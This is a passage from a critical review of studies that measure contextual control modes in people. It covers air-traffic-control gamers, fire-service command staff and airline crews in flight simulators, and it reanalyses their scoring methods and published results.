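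Kim and colleagues asked about mental capacity, which is broader than available time. A player may have a full minute before the next decision but be too busy remembering which aircraft are descending to use it.

Both questionnaires were behaviour-anchored, meaning they tied the possible answers to descriptions of behaviour. An invented item for this game might range from "I dealt with whichever aircraft was closest to trouble" to "I settled the landing order before the aircraft came near each other". The airline participants had instead marked a line from "scrambled" to "strategic". Descriptions help players mean the same thing by the same score, and it is easier to admit to having dealt with the nearest problem than to having been scrambled.

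Such items are hard to write well, though. An answer such as "I was too busy to plan" would measure both capacity and control mode, so the wording itself would make the two appear related. The descriptions also have to suit every level of the game. With two aircraft on the screen there is little to plan, so a player in full control might still choose the description of someone who only reacts.

### From demand to control mode

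Players felt they had less capacity when demand was higher, and more as they gained experience. They reported control modes nearer the strategic end of the scale when they had more capacity and more experience. Kim and colleagues also found that demand affected control mode at least partly by changing how much capacity players felt they had.

The simplest form of such an analysis uses two equations:

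capacity = constant + a × demand

mode = constant + b × capacity + c × demand

The first estimates how much capacity changes when demand rises by one level (a). The second estimates how much the mode changes with capacity when demand stays the same (b), and with demand when capacity stays the same (c). The product of a and b is the part of demand's effect on the mode that runs through capacity, and c is the rest.

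Suppose, using invented numbers, that each additional level of demand lowers the capacity rating by 0.8 points, and that each additional point of capacity goes with a mode rating 0.5 points higher. The path through capacity then lowers the mode rating by 0.4 points per level of demand. If the mode rating falls by 0.6 points per level in total, capacity accounts for two thirds of the fall.

This result fits Hollnagel's view that the control mode depends on how people experience a situation as well as on the situation itself. Two players with the same aircraft on the screen may work in different modes because only one of them feels able to cope.

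The first step has better support than the second. The researchers varied demand themselves, so they have good grounds for saying that higher demand lowered perceived capacity. They did not vary capacity separately, so the evidence for the second step is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. A player who fails to plan has to rescue one aircraft after another, which uses up attention. Hollnagel's model includes this possibility, since in it a loss of control leaves people with less time.

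An experiment could test the second step by giving players an unrelated task that takes up some of their capacity while the traffic stays the same. Rauffet similarly added secondary tasks in a different simulator, and most participants kept their control mode or moved to a more effective one, although a more complex main task did change the modes people adopted. Rauffet attributed the absence of a shift to less effective modes to learning. If that is right, practice can hide the effect of a heavier load, and an experiment needs to separate the effects of practice and load.

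Experience may also affect the mode without changing capacity. Kim and colleagues report that capacity mediates the effect of demand on the mode, but their conclusion extends this to experience. A player who has learned a standard way of spacing arrivals might plan further ahead in the third session without feeling any less busy. Three sessions are also too short to show much about how a controller's habits change over years at work.

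### What comparing people with themselves adds

If each of the 37 people had played only once, differences in skill could have explained the results. People who are better at such games may feel less stretched, plan more and score higher, which would link all three measures even if nobody's control mode changed with their capacity.

Repeated runs let researchers compare each player with themselves. Suppose one player rates capacity at 8 on an easy level and 6 on a hard one, and another rates it at 4 and 2. The players are four points apart on both levels, but a within-person analysis uses only the two-point drop that each shows. This excludes the effects of lasting differences in skill and in answering habits, such as always choosing high numbers.

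Comparing runs by the same player doesn't remove the effects of things that change from run to run. A near miss between two aircraft might leave a player feeling both overloaded and disorganised, however they had played the rest of the run. The player might also infer one answer from the other, reasoning that "I was swamped, so I must have been reacting." The link between capacity and mode would then be partly due to the meanings of the words. Kim and colleagues describe their findings as within-person evidence for a "mechanistic pathway", which is too strong for a step where both measures are self-reports about the same run.

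Researchers could also measure the mode from the game's logs. For two aircraft on course to meet, they could calculate how long before the meeting the player gave the instruction that separated them. Two minutes suggests a plan, while ten seconds suggests a reaction. Researchers would have to compare runs at the same level of demand, because heavy traffic can shorten this time for everyone. If players still acted earlier in the runs where they reported more capacity, the evidence for the middle of the pathway would no longer depend on self-report alone.

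### When planning helped and when it did not

Planful control was associated with better or worse performance depending on how much capacity players felt they had (a statistical interaction). The benefit appeared on complex tasks.

For a complex level of the game, it could take this form:

change in score for one step towards planful control = p + q × capacity

If p were −6 and q were 2, with capacity rated from 1 to 5, a more planful mode would add 4 points for a player rated 5, make no difference for a player rated 3, and subtract 4 points for a player rated 1. With these numbers, which are again invented, an average across all runs could hide the effect completely. A researcher who only correlated mode with performance might find nothing and conclude that control modes do not matter.

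A plausible reason for the pattern is that, when eight aircraft are arriving, a player with attention to spare can put them in order early and prevent several conflicts at once. A player without it may still be working out the order when the first two aircraft meet. On an easy level, reacting to each aircraft as it arrives may work just as well as planning.

This is better evidence than the airline experiment could offer that over-ambitious control harms performance. Kim and colleagues measured capacity separately, so they could identify a mismatch between mode and capacity without checking whether the run had gone badly. They also took performance from the logs. A good mood might raise a player's ratings of both capacity and mode, but it would not explain why the same planful rating went with good performance in some runs and poor performance in others.

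The direction of cause is still uncertain. Players can see how a game is going, so a player who is losing track of the aircraft may report low capacity for that reason. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* describes a related idea from Jean-Michel Hoc and René Amalberti, who linked people's sense of mastery over a situation to whether they consider their performance acceptable. If ratings of capacity partly reflect that sense of mastery, some of the apparent mismatches may be runs in which a player tried to plan, did badly and felt overwhelmed as a result.

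Kim and colleagues suggest training people to monitor their own mental resources and choose a control mode that fits. This training would help only if people judge their capacity reasonably well. Someone who habitually underestimates it would learn to give up planning too soon. The training should be tested in a trial where some players receive it and others spend the same time practising the game, since practice alone raised both capacity and control mode.

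Because of this interaction, observers would also need to know how much capacity a player had left before they judge a drop from tactical to opportunistic control to be a failure.

### Two people, two modes and a team

In a team, one member may be short of capacity while another has plenty. Stanton and colleagues assigned each four-person gas-network team one control mode per minute, which cannot show such differences. Paladugu, Nijveldt and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Selection in Teams*, identified a mode for each member of a two-person team as well as for the team.

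Their teams did a simulated search-and-retrieve task in Blocks World for Teams, a test environment in which players typically search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. The researchers varied the time pressure and analysed the data with Hollnagel's model. They found that individuals and teams adapted their control modes to maintain performance as the time demands changed. They concluded that systems should support a range of control strategies for both individuals and teams.

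Like the air traffic control study, the study of two-person teams treats a change of mode as a possible way of coping, not simply as a sign of decline. The teams' performance stayed steady while their modes changed, but they might have done equally well without the changes. Researchers could test this by comparing teams that changed mode with teams that did not, under the same time pressure.

A team's mode can differ from the average of its members' modes. Two players could each search their own half of the rooms in a careful order, yet both bring back a red block when the team needed only one, because neither had told the other. Each player would look tactical, but the team would look disorganised. In another team, one player might keep track of the sequence and send the other to fetch one block at a time. The team would then be following a plan even though the second player was only reacting.

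The finding that both levels adapted therefore does not show whether partners worked in the same mode. Partners' modes could also match without either person influencing the other, because both work under the same time limit. Suppose players are opportunistic 80% of the time under a tight limit and 20% under a loose one, and tactical otherwise. Two players who ignored each other would match 68% of the time under either limit (0.8² + 0.2²). If a researcher pooled the two conditions, each mode would make up half the total, chance agreement would appear to be 50%, and the extra 18 points would look like coordination. The researcher has to compare observed agreement with chance agreement separately for each time limit.

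Kannally, Paladugu and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject in *An Exploratory Study of Contextual Control Modes in Teamwork*, published in *Human Factors*. Three of the five authors had also worked on the 2022 paper, so the two papers do not count as evidence from independent groups. The work is also tied to the airline research through Martijn IJtsma, who leads the Ohio State team and is an author of both papers. IJtsma's doctoral thesis was on how human-robot teams adapt their strategies, and *CV Martijn IJtsma* lists Pritchett as the thesis adviser and Feigh as a committee member.

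The group also wants to measure modes so that it can design robots that work with people in more than one of them. A robot that can follow only a fixed plan would work poorly with someone who has just had to abandon a plan. Ohio State University's *Human-Robot Teaming* describes a project to develop and validate a way of identifying tactical and opportunistic collaboration, for work such as disaster response and space operations. The project leaves out the modes at both ends of Hollnagel's scale, but it covers the boundary that the gas-network teams crossed most often.

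## Fire-service command staff: combining observation and questionnaire in one score

Lindbom and colleagues, at Lund University in Sweden, published a full scoring key for control modes, which the gas-network researchers did not. An observer and the team both answer fixed questions about an exercise, and each answer adds points to one or more modes. In each five-minute interval, the mode with the most points becomes the team's mode.

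The idea came out of an earlier experiment with control modes, described in Bergström's *Escalation* (2012), in which 16 teams ran a simulated cruise ship through a stormy night on the Atlantic. The researchers described each team's style of coordination and judged which control mode it produced. For example, teams that made every decision together were swamped with reports as the situation got worse, and the researchers called their control scrambled. Bergström concluded that such judgements required too much theoretical knowledge and that different researchers' results would not be comparable. Lindbom, then publishing as Hanna Palmqvist, set out the new protocol in a 2010 master's thesis, which is why some later work calls it Palmqvist's.

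### The exercises

Lindbom and colleagues tested the protocol in May 2010 on 22 fire officers taking a course in Revinge, Sweden. The officers had long experience commanding at accident scenes, but most had never worked as command staff, who gather information at a head office and suggest options to the officer in charge. The course instructor divided them into two groups of eleven, one from northern Sweden and one from the south.

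Both groups spent about an hour on a first exercise, in which an aircraft with 85 passengers had crashed near a lake in a remote area. They then spent about two hours on an accident at a motorway exit involving a truck loaded with hazardous goods. Role-players acted as the personnel at the scene and answered by telephone or radio. The officers received no list of the information they needed, such as the weather forecast or how full the truck's tank was, so they had to think ahead to ask for it in time.

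### How answers become points

From the recordings, the evaluator coded the four signs of control that Lindbom and colleagues considered observable.

| Sign | Scrambled | Opportunistic | Tactical | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | None | Only what is needed now | For now and later, from some sources | For now and later, from all sources |
| Comparing options | There are no options | Accepts the first one | Evaluates them | Evaluates them |
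| Following a known procedure | No | No | Yes | No |
| A strong signal, such as an alarm, interrupts the plan | No | Yes | No | No |

When an answer fits several modes, they share one point equally. For example, scrambled, tactical and strategic control each get a third of a point if nothing interrupts the plan. A sign marked "not observed" adds no points. The evaluator has to list the available procedures and sources of information before the exercise to be able to tell "some sources" from "all sources".

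After the exercise, the officers filled in a questionnaire individually and then agreed on a joint version, and only the joint answers counted. The questionnaire covered things the evaluator could not see, such as whether the group had enough time, but also three of the signs in the table: seeking information, comparing options and following procedures. The researchers could therefore have checked how often the evaluator and the group agreed on these three signs, but they report no such comparison. They also don't report whether the eleven members of a group had answered differently as individuals.

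Each group answered the questionnaire separately for each of two or three periods of the exercise, such as before and after an event. If a one-hour exercise has two equal periods, each set of answers counts toward the score for six consecutive intervals, so any change of mode within a period comes only from the evaluator's coding.

The score for each mode is

observation points / 4 + questionnaire points / 9.

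The division stops the nine questionnaire items from outweighing the four observations. The two parts have the equal weight Bergström describes only when the evaluator can code all four signs. If two signs are missing, the observation points are still divided by four, so the questionnaire counts for twice as much as the observations.

### Ten minutes of the plane crash

Lindbom and colleagues show the whole calculation for two intervals from the northern group's first exercise. The questionnaire answers were the same for both.

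| Questionnaire item | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Worked towards known goals | Yes | Tactical ½, strategic ½ |
| Number of goals listed and also stated during the exercise | Two | Opportunistic 1 |
| Had enough time | No | Scrambled ½, opportunistic ½ |
| Chose the best option, not the first acceptable one | No | Scrambled ⅓, opportunistic ⅓, tactical ⅓ |
| Evaluated the outcome of actions | No | Scrambled 1 |
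| Could predict how the situation would develop | No | Scrambled ½, opportunistic ½ |
| Information sought | Only for the moment | Opportunistic 1 |
| Followed learned rules and procedures | Yes | Tactical 1 |
| Had time to use suitable procedures | No | Scrambled ½, opportunistic ½ |

Between minutes 25 and 30, the group looked for extra resources only because the officer in charge had asked about them, which the evaluator coded as opportunistic. The group also sent units meant to cover the fire station, without discussing whether others were available. This counted as accepting the first option, which was also coded as opportunistic. The group used suitable command-staff tools, which counted as following a procedure and was coded as tactical. The evaluator could not observe whether a strong signal had interrupted the plan.

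Between minutes 30 and 35, information was not flowing properly within the group, and nobody looked for more. The evaluator coded this as scrambled. The procedure item remained tactical because the group was still using its tools. The evaluator did not observe the other two signs.

| | Scrambled | Opportunistic | Tactical | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire points, both intervals | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
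| Observation points, minutes 25–30 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score, minutes 25–30** | 0.31 | **0.92** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Observation points, minutes 30–35 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score, minutes 30–35** | **0.56** | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

For example, the opportunistic score for the earlier interval is 2/4 + 3.8/9 = 0.92. Five minutes later, the group's opportunistic observation points had dropped from two to zero and its scrambled observation points had risen by one, so its mode fell from opportunistic to scrambled.

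The scrambled result depends on a single coding decision. Lindbom and colleagues found it hard to distinguish "no information sought", which they used when officers were clearly sitting and waiting for information, from "not observed", which they used when officers were busy with other tasks. If the evaluator had chosen "not observed" for minutes 30 to 35, the scrambled score would have dropped by 0.25 to 0.31, and the group would have been classed as tactical, by 0.45 to 0.42. This calculation is not in the paper, but it follows from the published numbers. One doubtful entry can therefore move a group two steps up the scale, from an apparent loss of control to an orderly use of procedures.

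### Why procedures count against strategic control

The scoring key also has a problem at the top of the scale. A command staff might consult every source, compare all its options, have plenty of time, predict how the accident will develop, and also use the checklists it learned in training. The paper does not work through this case, but its key gives the following points.

| Answers | Tactical | Strategic |
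|---|---|---|
| Observed: information from all sources | 0 | 1 |
| Observed: options evaluated | ½ | ½ |
| Observed: procedure followed | 1 | 0 |
| Observed: plan not interrupted | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| **Observation total, out of 4** | **1.83** | **1.83** |
| Questionnaire: chose the best option | 0 | 1 |
| Questionnaire: followed procedures | 1 | 0 |
| Questionnaire: evaluated outcomes | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Questionnaire: the six other items | 3 | 3 |
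| **Questionnaire total, out of 9** | **4.33** | **4.33** |

The staff scores 0.94 for both tactical and strategic control, even though every answer except those about procedures was the most strategic one possible. If the staff stopped using checklists and changed nothing else, it would be clearly strategic, scoring 1.06 for strategic control and 0.58 for tactical control.

This comes from treating a difference of emphasis as a yes-or-no question. A good command staff can use both predictions and procedures. For example, it can predict where a gas cloud will drift and then follow the standard procedure for evacuating the area.

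Only four of the thirteen items separate tactical from strategic control in this case: the range of sources, the choice of the best option, and the two about following procedures. Lindbom and colleagues report that the groups most often left the question about the best option blank or answered "don't know". They suggest this was because command staff present options and the officer in charge decides. If the imagined staff also left that question blank, they would lose a strategic point and be scored as tactical.

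In the slightly different observation table in Bergström's thesis, a strong signal that interrupts the plan counts towards strategic as well as opportunistic control. This looks like a mistake, since dropping a plan when the telephone rings is typical of opportunistic control. Anyone who scored the imagined staff from the thesis would still call it tactical, by 0.98 to 0.86.

### Results of the four sessions

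| Group | Plane crash | Hazardous goods |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Sweden | Mostly opportunistic, with three scrambled intervals and one tactical | Mostly tactical, with two intervals between tactical and opportunistic |
| Southern Sweden | Tactical throughout | Mostly tactical, with one interval between tactical and strategic |

The northern group did noticeably worse in the plane-crash session than in any other, but this was also the only session with an English questionnaire. The officers had trouble understanding it, and someone had to translate the questions on the spot. This could have affected the questionnaire half of the score, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the evaluator's observations in the worked example also pointed to opportunistic control.

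The northern group's improvement in the second exercise is also hard to interpret, because by then the group had had another hour of lectures, had practised once and knew the questions. The timing of the questionnaire had also changed. The officers filled it in before the instructor discussed their performance in the plane-crash exercise with them, but after the equivalent discussion of the hazardous-goods exercise. An encouraging instructor could have made the group's later answers more positive.

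The two groups also faced slightly different exercises, because the role-players wanted everyone to feel stressed and made things harder for a group that was coping well. This probably narrowed the gap between the groups, and it would be a serious problem for anyone using the scores to compare teams.

Lindbom and colleagues nevertheless thought the results seemed to reflect reality. The instructors considered the southern group generally better, and both the instructors and the groups felt that the second exercise had gone better than the first. The groups' opinions add little evidence, because their own answers already make up much of the score. The instructors' opinion is more useful, but with only two groups to rank, even a meaningless measure would agree with them half the time. Bergström is more cautious in the thesis, noting that the sample is small and that the model does not clearly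 imply that "better" means a higher and steadier mode.

No one compared the control modes with how quickly the groups completed their tasks or whether they achieved their goals. Lindbom and colleagues say that future studies need to examine this link, and that it matters greatly to the argument for using control to measure performance.

They also make a stronger claim, that the pilot gives the contextual control model "empirical validity" because loss of control in emergencies corresponded to the opportunistic or scrambled mode. But they had no separate measure of losing control and identified it from drops in the coded mode, so the mode after a loss was bound to be a lower one. The finding that the groups spent most of their time in the opportunistic and tactical modes is better support, because Hollnagel had expected it and the scoring key did not guarantee it.

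Lindbom and colleagues describe the observed signs as "clear and unambiguous", which is hard to reconcile with their trouble over information seeking. They report no second rater and leave inter-rater agreement to later research. Bergström's account of the pilot doesn't mention a second rater either. A second person coding the same recordings would have shown how often doubtful entries changed the mode. The recordings were difficult to work with because they came from several rooms and were full of noise from moving chairs. The researchers recommend smaller groups in no more than two rooms.

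### Five-minute and ten-minute intervals

The five-minute interval was a compromise. The evaluator might miss a change of mode in a longer interval, and the group might not have time to seek information, compare options and follow a procedure in a shorter one. Stanton and colleagues had used one-minute intervals for the gas-network teams, but they judged each minute as a whole and did not need to see four separate signs.

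Lindbom and colleagues also plotted all four sessions with ten-minute intervals beside the five-minute ones, but they do not discuss how the results differed or say which length is better. The scoring rules suggest how a longer interval could change the result. If the evaluator had treated minutes 25 to 35 of the plane crash as one interval, the observations would have been the same as for minutes 25 to 30, because the group sought some information during those ten minutes and accepted the first option it found. The whole interval would have been scored as opportunistic, and the scrambled period would not have appeared.

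Besides averaging out short changes, a longer interval also favours opportunistic control over scrambled control for two reasons, even if the group behaves in the same way. First, "no information sought" applies only if nobody looks for anything during the entire interval. If a group has a 30% chance of seeking nothing in any five minutes, and each interval is independent of the last, the chance for ten minutes is 9%. Second, a longer interval is more likely to include an interruption. If an alarm or call interrupts the plan in 20% of five-minute intervals, it will do so in 36% of ten-minute ones. Readers therefore can't directly compare how much time teams spent in each mode across studies that use different intervals.

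The interval also limits how precisely the researchers can measure duration. They report that each of the northern group's scrambled periods lasted five minutes, but this is the shortest period their method can record, so the actual periods may have lasted one minute or eight.

### Use in healthcare training

Berglund (2012), in *Assessing team performance in healthcare team training*, tried the protocol on medical professionals practising for emergencies. Berglund ran a pilot before the main study to allow for changes to the protocol. Bergström, who co-supervised the work, wanted a version that instructors could use during an exercise and in the discussion afterwards. The fire-service version was too slow for this, because the evaluator had to match up and analyse recordings from several rooms.

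Berglund found that the results were consistent with the model and that teamwork in medical emergencies relied heavily on procedures and guidelines. Berglund concluded that the protocol could be used in healthcare but had limitations that needed further research.

Reliance on procedures is plausible in medicine, where staff learn fixed sequences for emergencies such as cardiac arrest. But the original scoring key is least suited to this kind of work, because a resuscitation team that follows its guidelines gets tactical points from both the observer and its own questionnaire, however far ahead it is thinking. Unless Berglund changed those items, a team could have been scored as tactical whether it was only working through the steps or already preparing for the next complication.

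## Airline crews in a flight simulator: coding layers of control

The gas-network, airline-scheduling and fire-service researchers all rated how orderly people's control was. In a 2026 study of professional airline crews, Woltjer and colleagues also coded which control layers the crews were working on. The simulator sessions are more than ten years old and were part of Man4Gen, a European project on how pilots of highly automated aircraft cope with surprises. *Experimental Investigation of Flight Crew Strategies in Handling Unexpected Events* (Field, Woltjer and colleagues, 2015) described an early version of the analysis.

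### Two flights with unexpected failures

Twelve crews, each with a captain and a first officer, flew a simulated Boeing 747 towards a landing after a long flight. The wind strengthened and shifted during the final approach, and the runway disappeared from view. Every crew had to break off the landing and climb away (a go-around). During the climb, the autopilot stopped following the heading the pilots had set. Birds then hit the aircraft. Engine 1 failed, and engines 3 and 4 surged and stalled (the airflow through them broke down) until the pilots reduced their thrust. The crews could return to land immediately, or first stabilise the aircraft and find out what was wrong.

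Ten other crews took off from Amsterdam in a simulated Airbus A330 while a line of storms moved towards the airport. After about nine minutes, the oil in engine 2 began to overheat. If the crew did nothing for two minutes, a warning told them to shut the engine down. Lightning then caused a fault in a thrust lever and made the autothrust, which sets engine power automatically, work intermittently. The scenario's designers invented the autothrust fault, so the pilots could not look it up in a manual. Amsterdam was the more practical place to land, but it had strong crosswinds and was likely to close soon. The weather was better at other airports, such as Brussels.

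Three industry experts rated the crews in each experiment against a list of actions they expected from a good crew. For the damaged 747 engines, the list had seven items, such as reducing thrust on the surging engines and running the checklist for an engine failure. For the second approach, it had eight, including checking how well the aircraft could still be controlled and not landing with a tailwind. Each crew's score was the percentage of items it carried out. None of the 15 items covered whether the aircraft landed safely.

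In *Final report of research methods and results* (2015), Rankin, Ekström and colleagues warn against comparing the results of the two experiments, because the scenarios led the researchers to look for different things.

### From recordings to layers

The researchers first transcribed what the pilots said and did on the recordings. Three raters then used the data from two 747 crews to work out which activities belonged on which layer. They tried three and five layers before settling on four. They wrote the scheme down and extended it as they coded the remaining crews, discussing it until all three agreed.

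For the A330 crews, the researchers adapted the scheme and transcribed the recordings in ELAN, a program that places each utterance on a timeline and shows how long it lasted. They sorted the activities into twelve colour-coded types, so that a chart showed what the crew was doing on each layer and when.

They renamed the top two layers to match aviation terms. Targeting became goal setting, and monitoring became planning. The name "monitoring" was confusing because pilots also monitor instruments when regulating and tracking.

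A failing engine can produce activity on all four layers within a few minutes, as these examples from the 747 scheme show.

| Layer | Name in the A330 study | What the crew might do about the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Goal setting | Consider another runway or airport; think through a second go-around with less power |
| Monitoring | Planning | Find out the aircraft's condition; decide which checklist to start; change the route |
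| Regulating | Regulating (task execution) | Follow the procedure for running the engine at lower power; call out current values |
| Tracking | Tracking (action execution) | Move the thrust lever; watch the engine readings |

The raters had to judge the purpose of an activity as well as its content. In the 747 scheme, an air traffic control clearance to land counted as monitoring, but a clearance to turn immediately to a new heading counted as regulating. In the A330 scheme, deciding to switch off an engine's generator was planning, and switching it off was tracking. Woltjer and colleagues say the analysis requires considerable knowledge of aircraft and flight operations.

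The researchers report full consensus among the three raters, but this doesn't measure inter-rater agreement because the raters discussed every disputed item until they agreed. They would have reached full consensus whether they first disagreed about 2% of the items or 40%. The result shows that a small group with a shared background could settle on one reading of the recordings, but not that another group would reach the same reading from the written scheme. The researchers could have tested this easily by giving the scheme and one uncoded recording to two people who hadn't helped write the scheme.

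Two of the three raters also judged the control modes of the 747 crews. They found the number of goals hard to define in practice, so they relied mainly on Hollnagel and Woods's other parameters. They also allowed mixed ratings, such as tactical control with some opportunistic features.

The raters coded each crew's control mode separately for managing the engines and for flying the second approach, although the two activities largely overlapped. They rated Crew 5 between scrambled and opportunistic on the engines, but mainly tactical on the approach. Coding a single mode for each minute would have hidden this difference.

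### Discussion without action, and action without evaluation

The 747 crews with higher expert ratings moved regularly between the layers. Typically, a procedure or checklist prompted an activity on the monitoring layer. The pilots then discussed it and decided what to do on the regulating layer, and carried out the decision by regulating or tracking. They watched the result and discussed it again, and occasionally they reconsidered the goal, such as which runway to use.

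Crew 6 worked in this way. It evaluated the engines, acted, evaluated the result, acted again and then reassessed the situation. The experts scored its engine management at 71%, the highest score for that activity. The crew handled the autopilot similarly. It had switched the autopilot off before the heading fault appeared. Later, the crew decided to switch the autopilot back on to reduce the pilots' workload, did so, and checked how it performed.

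Woltjer and colleagues labelled crew 5's handling of the engines "Discussion and inaction". The pilots talked at length without settling what state the engines were in, and then had too little time left to decide and act. They scored 29%. Crew 12, by contrast, acted on the engines immediately with little evaluation, then turned early towards the runway, which left it short of time. It scored 14%.

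Hollnagel's model treats available time as a main cause of the control mode, but these crews partly determined how much time they had. Crews 1, 6 and 10 made time before they dealt with the engines in detail. The raters judged the *subjectively* available time mainly from recordings. A crew that looked rushed may have felt it had plenty of time, which could be why it turned early.

Man4Gen's *Final Report Summary* describes a common way crews got stuck in the project's early experiments. Most crews first concentrated on the surging and failed engines, and often carried out the first steps correctly. Many then stopped there and landed as soon as they could, without assessing how well the aircraft could fly or checking the weather. Some exceeded safety margins as a result. Scored only on engine procedures, these crews could have looked competent. Coding the layers of control shows that their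 work on the engines never led them to reconsider their plan or goal.

### How the modes compared with the expert ratings

Woltjer and colleagues rated the modes of nine of the twelve 747 crews.

| Crew | Mode with the engines | Expert score | Mode on the second approach | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 63% |
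| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0% |
| 5 | Between scrambled and opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 38% |
| 6 | Between tactical and strategic | 71% | Between tactical and strategic | 75% |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
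| 12 | Partly opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |

Crews 6 and 12 fit the expected pattern, as one was high in both control mode and score and the other was low in both. Crew 8 was an exception. It handled the engines with quick actions and little discussion, which the raters considered opportunistic, yet it earned the same 57% as crew 10, which was mainly strategic. Crew 8 may have known which actions the experts wanted. On the second approach, crew 2 had unclear plans and trouble with the automation but scored as well as crew 1.

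The researchers numbered the modes from 1 (scrambled) to 4 (strategic), with fractions for mixed ratings, but only to draw a chart. They ran no statistical tests because they did not consider the two measures comparable interval scales, on which every step is the same size. Nobody knows whether the step from scrambled to opportunistic control equals the step from tactical to strategic, or whether running a checklist should count as much as avoiding a tailwind.

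This is a good reason not to calculate an ordinary correlation, but the order of the crews can still be compared. Nine crews make 36 pairs. For the engines, 28 pairs differed in both mode and expert score, and in 24 of them the crew with the higher mode also had the higher score. For the second approach, 31 pairs differed in both, and the orders matched in 28. If the measures were unrelated, about half the pairs would match. These counts are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from its tables by placing each mixed rating between the modes it combines.

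This close match probably overstates the relation. Woltjer and colleagues had limited time for the analysis and wanted to cover the widest range of performance, so they chose five crews from near the bottom of the expert scores and four from near the top. Crews in the middle are the hardest to rank, and leaving them out makes almost any related measure look better. The three missing crews would have added 30 pairs to each comparison. If those pairs had shown no relation, the share of matching pairs for the engines would have fallen from 86% to 67%. That assumption is pessimistic, but data from nine selected crews can't establish by how much.

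The two measures also overlap in the behaviour they cover. A crew gets a higher control mode for evaluating its situation in detail, and six of the eight expert items for the second approach are about gathering, reviewing or discussing information. A crew that discussed the condition of the aircraft would therefore tend to do well on both measures.

The coding may reflect how much a crew talks more than how much it plans. As in the gas-network study, silent planning leaves nothing to code, so a quiet crew will appear less active on the upper layers. Some expert items required the crew to say something, for instance that the engines were surging. Man4Gen reports that crews also received better ratings when the pilot flying explained more of what they were doing during the go-around and the final approach. Explaining their actions may well help a crew fly safely, but it could also make an equally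 well-controlled flight easier to score.

Woltjer and colleagues describe the expert ratings and the coding as independent, and treat their agreement as evidence that the coding is valid. However, they selected the crews by their expert scores, and they do not say that the two people who judged the modes were unaware of those scores. One of the two, Joris Field, was also the lead author of a 2016 paper on the expert ratings. The researchers also criticise the ratings for merely counting whether crews did what experts expected. If they are right, agreement with the ratings is only modest support for the coding.

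### Choosing between Amsterdam and Brussels

The tables for the A330 flight cover nine of the ten crews. Four landed at Brussels and four at Amsterdam. Crew 104 tried to land at Amsterdam twice before it went to Brussels.

The researchers chose six expert items that concerned thinking ahead, such as collecting weather reports for nearby airports. The four crews that went straight to Brussels carried out at least four of the six, and the other five crews at most three. The gap between the two groups depends on one item, which was not landing at Amsterdam. Without it, crew 102, which landed at Brussels, and crew 109, which landed at Amsterdam, would both have scored three out of five.

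Woltjer and colleagues compared what the crews did in the five minutes after they decided to cancel the flight. They counted an activity as an action if it was on the regulating or tracking layer and changed the situation directly, such as lowering the landing gear. They counted the rest as planning, from preparing to increase speed to choosing an airport. Actions made up 48.1% of activity in crews that landed at Amsterdam and 23.5% in those that landed at Brussels.

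The Amsterdam crews planned about as often as the Brussels crews and acted more, even though the percentages suggest that they neglected planning. Amsterdam had 13 actions out of 27 activities and Brussels had 4 out of 17, which leaves 14 planning activities for Amsterdam and 13 for Brussels. The percentages are shares of activities, not of time, although both the 2015 report and the 2026 paper describe them as shares of time. The counts are small enough for coding decisions to matter. If the raters had counted three of the Brussels planning activities as actions, the Brussels share of actions would have risen from 23.5% to 41%.

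Because the kind of planning may matter more than the amount, the researchers separated short-term planning, such as preparing to continue a descent, from long-term planning, such as choosing an airport or asking about the weather there. Plotting the two kinds over time still showed no clear pattern. The researchers then grouped the crews by their scores on the six items, studied how each crew had reached its decision, and identified four strategies, two in each group.

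In the higher-scoring group, crews using either strategy gathered information early and considered what it meant for the rest of the flight. In the lower-scoring group, some crews focused on short-term problems such as the engines, the descent and nearby storms until they were close to Amsterdam. Others quickly chose Amsterdam after checking only the weather there. The higher-scoring crews generally took less time to decide, but a quick decision was not a reliable sign of good control because some lower-scoring crews also decided quickly.

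Interviews after the flights support this account. Rankin and colleagues report that few of the crews that landed at Amsterdam had considered going anywhere else, because, the crews said, it was their home base. The bad weather on arrival surprised most of them. Crews that got stuck in short-term plans also felt pressed for time towards the end of the flight, while those with a fuller picture of their options did not. This evidence comes from the pilots, so it does not depend on which layer a rater chose. But the pilots knew by then how the flight had ended, and a difficult landing may have made the last few minutes seem more rushed.

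The four strategies describe these nine crews, and the researchers developed them after sorting the crews by score. To test whether the strategies predict performance, other raters would have to identify them in new crews without seeing the scores or the end of the flight.

Training might also explain the difference between the groups. Man4Gen developed a procedure for unexpected situations in which pilots stabilise the flight path, deal with immediate threats, plan for the short term, identify the problem, act on it and then plan for the long term. *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck* describes a 2015 experiment that tested a problem-solving strategy from the project with 14 Airbus crews. The project also compared crews that used its procedure with crews that did not. Woltjer and colleagues don't say whether any of their A330 crews had learned the procedure. If some had, the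 training could have led them both to plan further ahead and to earn better ratings.

### What the activity counts show

Woltjer and colleagues also counted each A330 crew's activities on every layer. Because some flights lasted much longer than others, they divided the number of goal-setting and regulating activities by the number of planning activities. They concluded that better-rated crews tended to do more goal setting and less regulating relative to planning.

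The table below shows both ratios, recalculated from the published counts. The expert score is how many of the six items on thinking ahead the crew carried out.

| Crew | Expert score | All activities | Goal setting ÷ planning | Regulating ÷ planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 6 | 28 | 5/14 = 0.36 | 5/14 = 0.36 |
| 108 | 6 | 63 | 6/33 = 0.18 | 18/33 = 0.55 |
| 101 | 5 | 46 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
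| 102 | 4 | 76 | 7/36 = 0.19 | 28/36 = 0.78 |
| 104 | 3 | 200 | 10/93 = 0.11 | 79/93 = 0.85 |
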